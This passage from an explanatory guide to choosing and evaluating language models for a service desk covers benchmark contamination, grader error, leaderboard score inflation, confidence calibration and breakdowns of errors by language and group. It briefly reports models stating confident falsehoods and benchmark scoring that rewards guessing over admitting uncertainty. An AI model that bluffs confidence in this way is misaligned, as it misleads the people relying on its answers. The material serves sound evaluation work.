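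McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark where they examined it. Larger token budgets helped on some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but helped much less on others. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide an improvement. The researchers want evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets. The service desk needs scores from the low end of that range, because each message gets one quick answer and nobody tells the model whether it was right. The company should also fix the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works on an answer, at the level it can afford in daily use.

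When answers are free text, the choice of grader can affect the test score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three LLMs graded 141 responses for safety. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average result, and disagreements between graders over particular responses accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

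Adding test items does not remove error that comes from the grader. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that accounted for such sources of error. The service desk avoids this problem because each answer is a team name, but a company scoring written replies should use several graders and check their scores against human scores.

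### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A benchmark can also fail because models learned its answers in training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so after receiving only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

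The tests used to grade solutions were often wrong too. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

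The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks, but it still means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. If those tasks can't be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also identified 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder leaks.

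Even a clean benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model to estimate overall ability from one test score. On the same mathematics test, the estimate's margin of error is about five times larger at a score of 95% than at 50%. A benchmark may also measure something other than the ability it is meant to test. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few measure abilities rigorously.

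### Reporting standards, and who follows them

Most of these problems would be easier to spot if each score came with a record of how the tester produced it. Batzner and colleagues propose a shared format for such records. Each record includes who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means, including whether higher is better. An optional companion file contains the individual prompts, answers and scores needed for a paired comparison. Their software converts results from three common testing programs into this format, and their public database covers 22,235 models.

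IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that researchers used the format to compare new runs with the official records of HELM, a long-standing leaderboard. Most scores matched, and the team traced the remaining differences to procedural faults.

Another standard, STREAM, specifies what a report should state about an evaluation, but according to the comparison in *Evaluation Cards* it has no format for the data from each run. AI 800-3, a 2026 publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the statistics. As Messing summarises it, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. The service desk needs the second measure, because its future messages will differ from those 1,000.

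Few published results meet these standards. *Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

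A developer may have published a setting that is missing from a database. Anthropic, for example, gives its trial counts and tools for SWE-bench Verified in its release documents, where software may miss them. But a buyer comparing twenty models can't search twenty documents for footnotes. According to EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, the live version of the tool, 78% of 134,652 combinations now have a missing setting. That share has fallen, but the collection has more than doubled, so the fall may come from new sources rather than better reporting.

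Error bars are becoming more common but are easy to misread. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, developers who plot them almost always show one standard error. Such a bar covers about 68% of the likely variation and is roughly half as long as a 95% interval.

### The dispute over public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, uses votes instead of an answer key. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Its advantages are that visitors keep supplying new questions, so a model can't simply memorise the test, and that the voters don't work for the developer. Miller also credits the site with popularising confidence intervals in the field.

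Critics say developers can inflate their models' scores. Messing cites a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues documented developers testing several private versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This raises the published score even when all the versions are equally good. If the service desk tried ten versions of model B, each with a true accuracy of 79%, on separate sets of 1,000 messages, the best would score about 81% on average.

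According to The Decoder, Meta admitted using a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that it had specially tuned for conversation.

The Arena's operators replied to Singh and colleagues that they invite every developer to submit more models for testing, and that a developer who tests more is not treating others unfairly. This reply answers the complaint about unequal access better than the one about inflated ratings. A rating that is the best of ten attempts still misleads someone choosing a model, however many its rivals could have made.

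A very small share of the votes can also decide which model ranks first. Messing cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model. This mostly shows that the leading models are nearly tied, and it doesn't mean the lower rankings are wrong. Wang adds that a single rating per model combines its results against every opponent, so it can hide how two particular models compare.

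Other leaderboards run the tests themselves. Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings across models for its own evaluations. Developers can fairly object that a common setup may leave out the tools they trained their models to use. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations test each model before release in both the common setup and the developer's own, and publish both scores. The common setup is better for drawing up a buyer's shortlist, but the final choice should depend on a test in the buyer's own software.

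### Building a test set of one's own

For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build LLM products and found that their test sets were often informal. The sets included easy, medium and hard cases, irrelevant questions, and sensitive requests such as abusive messages. These are all worth testing, but a model's score on such a set can't show how often it will be right in use, because the set contains a far larger share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic.

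The company should therefore start with a random sample of recent messages, covering busy and quiet periods. Two people should label each message independently, and a third should settle disagreements. If the two often disagree, the categories need clearer definitions before anyone tests a model. The company should also check whether the API's terms let the provider train on its messages, since that could leak the test.

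To check that the sample is representative, the company can compare it with the full message log on any feature it can count, such as team, language, length and time of day. If 10% of all messages concern refunds, a random sample of 1,000 should contain between about 80 and 120 of them. A count well outside that range suggests the sampling went wrong. A sample that matches the log on these features may still differ on others, so drawing a fresh sample every few months is a useful second check.

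Difficult cases belong in a separate set, which can grow over time. Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns each failure into new test cases and checks every revised prompt against them. In a study with 16 users, people built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions with this tool than with a simpler one. Such a set is good for catching old mistakes that return, but poor for choosing between models. If the company collected its cases from A's failures, A would look worse than B even if they were equally good. Messages the company used while improving a prompt can also bias the comparison, so it should keep some back for the final one.

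*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another check, comparing two samples from the same model. The company can do this by running model A twice and treating the runs as two candidates. A clear difference between their scores would usually point to a fault in the testing procedure.

Finally, someone should read the 100 messages on which only one model was right, without knowing which model gave which answer. A's lead comes entirely from these messages, and a few wrong labels may account for it. If B's answer turned out to be correct on just 15 of the 65 messages credited only to A, the models would be tied at 50 each.

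## Checking a model's confidence estimates

Model A sent 820 of the 1,000 test messages to the right team and 180 to the wrong one. If the company knew which answers were doubtful, its staff could check only those. To identify them, the company needs a confidence estimate for each answer. Hardly any of the practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed asked for such estimates.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

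| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | An API that returns them, or the weights | None |
| Asking the model for a number | Any way of sending it text | A few tokens |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Any way of sending it text | Ten samples cost ten times as much |
| Separately trained predictor | Past answers marked right or wrong, and the weights if it uses activations | Little, once someone has labelled the data and trained it |

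To use log-probabilities, the company adds them up over the tokens of the team name and converts the sum back into a probability. This works well for short answers. A long reply can be correct in many wordings, each improbable, so a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased it another way. When a reasoning model writes "Billing", its chain of thought has usually already reached that answer, so the probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

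The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this number is just more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

To estimate confidence by repeated sampling, the company runs the same message through the model ten times. If eight runs choose Billing, the estimated confidence in that answer is 80%. A model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain under this method. Free-text answers must also be grouped by meaning before they can be counted.

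A predictor can be trained on past answers to predict which new ones are likely to be wrong. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses the whole record of a run by an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools). Predictors can also use a model's activations, which can contain information missing from its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern in the activations that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the pattern behind the confidence number the model states.

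Decision models, available since September 2026, are another option for tasks like routing. They choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each item. The start-up TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, and OpenAI followed in October with its Decisions API. According to Willison (2026), in *Release*, Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and OpenAI's API costs 10 cents.

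### Which APIs return log-probabilities

Most leading models no longer return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra does not support them. Some older OpenAI models return them if the customer turns reasoning off, but a developer on the company's forum reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list came back empty whenever the request also forced the answer into a fixed format. A routing system would normally force a fixed format to guarantee a valid team name.

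Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but newer models did not. When a developer asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, the reply was that it was intended for all 3.X models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models in September 2026, including Claude, GPT-5.6, Gemini and several open-weight families. None of the APIs returned usable token probabilities. All requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers, so some hosts of open-weight models may return more when called directly. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get all the probabilities.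 External evaluators can sometimes get them for closed models as part of audit access.

### Measuring calibration

The company therefore asks model A to state its confidence, and sorts the 1,000 answers by the number it gave.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | 60% | 10 points |
| 85% | 300 | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 92% | 3 points |

A reliability diagram plots these groups with stated confidence along the bottom and actual accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three of model A's points lie below it, so model A is overconfident.

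Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

For model A, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.05. With groups of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.014 because of chance. The ECE also depends on how the tester forms the groups. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than Jev with groups of equal width and slightly worse with groups of equal size.

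The Brier score needs no groups. It takes the stated probability p for each answer, sets y to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A's Brier score is 0.136, and lower is better. If a model gives confidence p to an answer whose true chance of being right is q, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. Some researchers add up the squared differences over every option instead of using only the chosen answer, which gives larger numbers, so Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable.

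A well-calibrated model's confidence may still not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose model A gave 82% confidence to every message. Its ECE would be zero, because 82% of its answers are right, but the confidence would not help the company choose which messages to check. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.71, but would score 0.5 if it gave every message 82% confidence.

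Poor calibration is much easier to fix. The company can read A's 95% as 92%, its 85% as 80% and its 70% as 60%. On these 1,000 messages, that brings the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.133, but the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers by confidence hasn't changed.

### Setting a threshold for human review

If the company automates only the 95% group, it handles half its messages without a person, and 8% of those go to the wrong team. If it automates everything, 18% go to the wrong team. The better choice depends on how serious a misrouted message is.

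Suppose a check costs R, a wrongly routed message costs L, and the person checking always gets it right. Automating a group with accuracy a costs (1 − a) × L per message, so it is worthwhile when

a > 1 − R/L

The table gives the total cost for 1,000 messages if each check costs €1.

| Cost of an error | Accuracy needed | Check everything | Automate the 95% group | Automate the 85% and 95% groups | Automate everything |
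|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 50% | €1,000 | €580 | €400 | €360 |
| €4 | 75% | €1,000 | €660 | €600 | €720 |
| €10 | 90% | €1,000 | €900 | €1,200 | €1,800 |
| €20 | 95% | €1,000 | €1,300 | €2,200 | €3,600 |

The formula must use measured accuracy. If each error costs €15, the company needs 93.3% accuracy. A's stated 95% meets that requirement, but its measured 92% does not, so automating that group would cost €100 more than checking it. If reviewers also make mistakes, the required accuracy falls by their error rate.

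The 8% is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 5.6% to 10.4%. At €10 per error the break-even point is 10%, so automating is probably worthwhile, but not certain to be. To estimate an error rate of 8% to within 2 percentage points, the company would need about 700 labelled messages in that group. Some companies decide based on far fewer examples. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a manager at the software company Box describes sending lower-confidence documents to reviewers and reports unchanged accuracy on 30 test cases.

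Default thresholds are risky for the same reason. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a model that scores every faulty case at 0.40 and every sound one at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups, but the usual default of 0.50 would miss every faulty case.

Cases where a model has low confidence can go to a stronger model instead of a person. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This combination had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much.

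### How well current models state their confidence

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, using the probability of the token "True". OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 showed good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after it. Companies have long since replaced the models behind both findings, and most customers can no longer get the token probabilities used in the GPT-4 plots.

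ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, with a stated probability for every answer. Guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but it tied with Opus to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it can't settle which was better calibrated.

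Ibrahim and Zaki tested newer models on 15 main tasks, such as recognising emotion or political ideology in text. They added one line to each prompt asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Jev returned its own probabilities. The figures below are medians across tasks.

| Model | ECE | Share of answers at 90% confidence or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
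| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A company that automated every case where the model's confidence was above 90% would get very different results from Fable and Luna. The gap between developers' models may be partly due to settings, since the OpenAI and Gemini models ran at low reasoning effort. People also disagree about the right labels on such tasks, which makes every model look more overconfident than it is.

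Post-training can improve calibration as well as damage it. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to immediately give the probabilities it would otherwise have reached after reasoning. On 10,938 questions, its ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.015 and its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.2%. Part of the improvement in calibration may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers took the original model's probabilities from its written answers and the trained model's from its token probabilities. Reasoning also lowered the ECE of every model they tested both with and without it.

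Small models' confidence estimates are often much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for a numerical confidence estimate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Using such expressions to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

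### When the inputs change

Good calibration on one kind of input is weak evidence of good calibration on another. On Duan and colleagues' broad benchmark, Jev had an ECE of 0.053. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, its median ECE was 0.157, but it reached 0.538 on a task about empathy in support conversations. Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of those items and got 38% of them right. Its lowest ECE in the study, 0.063, was on Indian English dialect, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected trouble.

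Even the direction of a model's calibration error can change. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) measured Jev's calibration slope on police crash reports. The slope is below 1 if a model's probabilities are too extreme and above 1 if they are not extreme enough. Jev's slope was 1.63, so it was underconfident on these reports.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) describes the test closest to the service desk. Jev sorted each message into one of 77 categories and was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Answers given with full confidence, 41% of the total, were right 97.5% of the time, but answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time. With a target of 95% accuracy, 58% to 60% of messages could be handled without human review.

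Islam then corrected the probabilities by temperature scaling, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, T = 1.5 lowers a probability of 95% to about 88%. Fitting T on 50 labelled messages cut the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 did hardly any better. Scaling leaves a probability of zero unchanged, and Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of messages. Islam, who works for a consultancy, used a public dataset that may have been in Jev's training data, so results could be worse on a company's own messages.

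Vague messages are a particular risk for a service desk. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that leave out what they refer to, as a customer might when writing "it still doesn't work". Models that answered anyway were wrong 52% of the time, and only 5.7% of their answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Their wrong answers to these questions expressed doubt roughly as rarely as wrong answers to complete questions.

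The company should keep having a person label a small random sample of the messages it handles automatically. Otherwise it will collect new labels only for doubtful messages and won't notice if accuracy in the 95% group falls.

### Confidence in long agent tasks

An agent that needs 13 correct decisions in a row, each with a 95% chance of being right, will succeed only about half the time if the errors are independent. High confidence in each step therefore doesn't justify high confidence in the result. When Duan and colleagues used Jev to choose a customer-service agent's actions on tau-bench, the typical run time fell from 267 to 161 seconds, but the success rate also fell, from 77.6% to 66.1%.

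*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence can reveal a failing run early enough to stop it. Five open-weight models searched the web to answer hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. It outperformed token probabilities and, in most comparisons, agreement among eight runs. Halfway through a run, no measure had an AUROC above 0.60, and combining several did not help.

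The likely reason is that agents change direction. In 87% of runs on one benchmark, the agent switched to a new line of search at least once, so its early confidence often concerned an approach it later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. This doesn't help if a step along the way can do damage, such as issuing a refund.

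The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents severely overconfident, while verification tools keep their confidence closer to their accuracy.

### The argument that scoring rules reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods partly because training and testing reward guesses. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 20% sure of an answer therefore scores 0.2 points more on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks scored this way.

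Taking away points for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess when unsure. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that is 20% sure loses 2.2 points on average by guessing. The Brier score, where lower is better, discourages bluffing without requiring the model to abstain. If the model is 20% sure, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming 90% gives 0.65. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination, because the main benchmarks dominate the leaderboards. By that reasoning, a separate test like ConfidenceBench will have little influence.

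The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. Developers test Claude models on the same benchmarks, yet recent Claude models stated fairly well-calibrated confidence in Ibrahim and Zaki's study. This suggests that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't necessarily ruin the calibration of stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues could still be right, since a model can guess in a test and accurately state 20% confidence when asked for a number. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also suggests that post-training contributes to the problem, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and new benchmark scoring would not change that.

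A benchmark's penalty for errors also reflects one estimate of what an error costs. A benchmark with t = 0.75 rewards a model for abstaining whenever it is less than 75% sure, but the service desk would want an answer even when the model is only 60% sure if a wrongly routed message cost only €2. A benchmark that scores stated probabilities is more useful to such a company, because the company can then choose its own threshold.

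## Breaking errors down by group, input and type

The service desk's 1,000 test messages include 100 in Spanish. Model A sends 60 of these to the right team and model B sends 75, even though A leads by 3 points overall. The overall scores don't show B's advantage in Spanish because the other 900 messages together carry nine times as much weight.

| Messages | Number | A right | B right | Only A right | Only B right | Lead, with 95% interval |
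|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 100 | 60% | 75% | 5 | 20 | B by 15 points (6 to 24) |
| Other languages | 900 | 84.4% | 79.4% | 60 | 15 | A by 5 points (3 to 7) |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 79% | 65 | 35 | A by 3 points (1 to 5) |

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. It works equally well for any slice, a subset of test cases that share a feature such as topic, length or language.

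### How one slice can change the choice of model

If a share s of the company's messages is in Spanish, A's overall lead in percentage points is 5(1 − s) − 15s, or 5 − 20s. At the current share of 10%, A leads by 3 points, and at 25% the lead disappears. A company about to open an office in Madrid might therefore do better with B.

The choice can also reverse if some mistakes do more harm than others. Per 1,000 messages, A makes 15 more mistakes than B in Spanish and 45 fewer in other languages. B is therefore the better choice if a mistake in Spanish does more than three times as much harm as one in another language, perhaps because few of the staff can read a misrouted Spanish message and pass it on. The company could also send Spanish messages to B and everything else to A, which would have routed 835 of the 1,000 correctly. That figure is slightly inflated because the company would be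 choosing the split and measuring its accuracy on the same messages.

The interval for B's lead in Spanish is wide, and more Spanish messages would narrow it. The variance of the paired differences is 0.2275, so an interval of h on either side needs

n = 0.2275 × (1.96 / h)²

The company needs about 350 Spanish messages, 250 more than it has, for a margin of error of 5 points either side. For 3 points it needs about 970. A random sample would have to contain 2,500 new messages to include 250 Spanish ones, so the company would have far fewer to label if it searched the log for Spanish messages and labeled only those. It must then give Spanish messages their true 10% weight when it recalculates the overall scores.

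### Choosing slices and testing them

The company should list its slices before it looks at any scores. It should start with the system's purpose and consider who writes to the service desk, in which languages, through which channels and about what. It should also include any kind of message where a mistake would do unusual harm, such as a report of a stolen card.

Next the company needs those attributes for every test message. The log may already hold the channel and the customer's country, but someone may have to label the topic by hand. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that such design choices influence the results and asks evaluators to document them. For example, the company has to decide whether a message that is half Spanish and half English counts as Spanish, and should write the rule down before anyone can see which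 answer favours which model.

Combining features makes slices very small. If ten of the Spanish messages concern refunds and A gets six right, the interval extends about 30 points either side of 60%. The company should show the number of messages next to every rate and collect more messages when a result is this uncertain.

Checking many slices also produces false alarms. If two models were equally good on 20 independent slices, testing each slice at the usual 5% level would find a "significant" difference in at least one of them 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of slices. On 25 of the Spanish messages, only one of the two models was right, one model on 20 and the other on 5. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time, so the difference is significant if 10 slices were tested (a threshold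 of 0.5%) but not if 20 were (0.25%).

The correction reduces false alarms, but it also means missing some real failures. If a company can label 250 more messages, it is usually better to treat a suspicious slice as a possible failure and test it again on new data. The second test covers only one slice, so the ordinary 5% level applies.

Someone then has to read the errors, because the test itself may be wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on mathematics problems in eleven languages. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one set of problems lacked a clause that the answer depended on, so the models were solving a different problem from the one in the answer key. In a table of scores by language, this would have counted against the models.

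### Gender Shades and the audits that followed

The best-known breakdown of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. It used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labelled by gender and skin type. The table gives the error rates.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
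|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The 6.0% for Face++ on lighter-skinned women doesn't fit the paper's own totals, which imply nearly 10%.)

Looking at gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group and failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women. Photo quality could also have explained the differences, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African photos, which were of consistent quality and included many people of both skin types. All of Microsoft's errors on those photos were on darker-skinned women.

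An overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in this set but 4.4% of those in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. Weighted by IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's error rates for the four groups would average about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, with no change to the program.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up audit, found that all three companies named in the original audit had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, did much worse on this group, with error rates of 31.37% and 22.50%. This suggests that publishing the breakdown prompted the improvement, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how fast they were improving on their own.

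The improvements were narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft's and Amazon's systems on several tasks and found the smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task that auditors had publicly examined. When the systems guessed age, error rates for the best and worst groups differed by about 29 percentage points at both companies.

Systems in use still show large gaps in error rates between groups. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a face-search program that police run on a national database of custody photos. At one of the lower settings, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a December 2025 news report in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police argued for keeping the program because a more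 accurate version produced fewer suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November. The Home Office says the replacement has no "statistically significant" bias, but that means little without the size of the test, since a small test can miss a large gap.

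### Six chatbots in English and Spanish

The accuracy of recent chatbots also varies by language. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) tested six chatbots with 150 questions each about voting in ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish. 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers.

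| Model (June 2026) | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 points |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 23 points |

Someone choosing by the English scores would see little difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but their Spanish scores differ by about 18 points or more. With 150 questions per language, Muse Spark's drop is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5's drop could be chance if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, though comparing the answers question by question might settle it. The researchers asked each question only once, and they collected Muse Spark's answers by hand because Meta offers no comparable API.

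About 64% of the drop for Spanish speakers came from one type of error, incomplete answers, which got the main point right but left out a detail such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The breakdown by state separates problems with sources from problems with particular models. In Arizona no model scored above 70%, and five of the six gave an outdated deadline for correcting a signature, which suggests they all relied on sources that were outdated or hard to find. In Ohio the models ranged from 30% to 83%, so a user there could solve much of the problem by switching models. The gap between English and Spanish also depended on the kind of question. When the researchers asked leading questions based on false election claims, the models rejected the claim 91% of the time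 in English and 89% in Spanish.

### When nobody knows who the users are

The service desk can see which language a message is in but not the writer's ethnicity, age or disability, and it probably has no record of them. Balayn and colleagues found that quality assessors often don't know who the end users are.

The law can also limit breakdowns by group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Even where collection is legal, *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) asks whether people have given meaningful consent, can delete their data later and can describe themselves in their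 own words.

The most direct workaround is to ask a sample of customers to volunteer the information. This respects their choice, but those who answer may differ from those who refuse, and the sample may include too few people from small groups for reliable measurement.

A company can also guess the group from a proxy, such as a surname, an address or a style of writing. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose model A is right on 85% of English messages from native speakers and 65% of those from people writing in a second language. If only 70% of the messages that a tool marks as second-language really are, and 5% of the messages it doesn't mark are too, the measured accuracies are 84% and 71%, a gap of 13 points instead of 20. A proxy can also exaggerate a gap. For example, a tool that marks every misspelt message as second-language will put hurried, confusing messages from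 native speakers into that group. Guessing someone's ethnicity without asking also raises the same privacy concerns that kept the company from recording it.

A visible feature is sometimes more useful than a social category for grouping errors. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each contains many skin tones. People still had to judge skin type from photos.

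Testers can avoid using personal records by changing one feature of the input and keeping the rest the same. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI rated American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian ones. Everyone read the same script, so word choice can't explain the gap. The service desk could have second-language writers rephrase 200 of its messages and see how many go to a different team. This is probably the best option for a small company, but rephrased messages may be tidier than real ones, and the test doesn't measure how many customers write that way.

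An outside body could also hold the group data and return only the totals. Both the company and its customers would have to trust that body, and totals for very small groups can still identify individuals.

### Searching for weak slices that nobody listed

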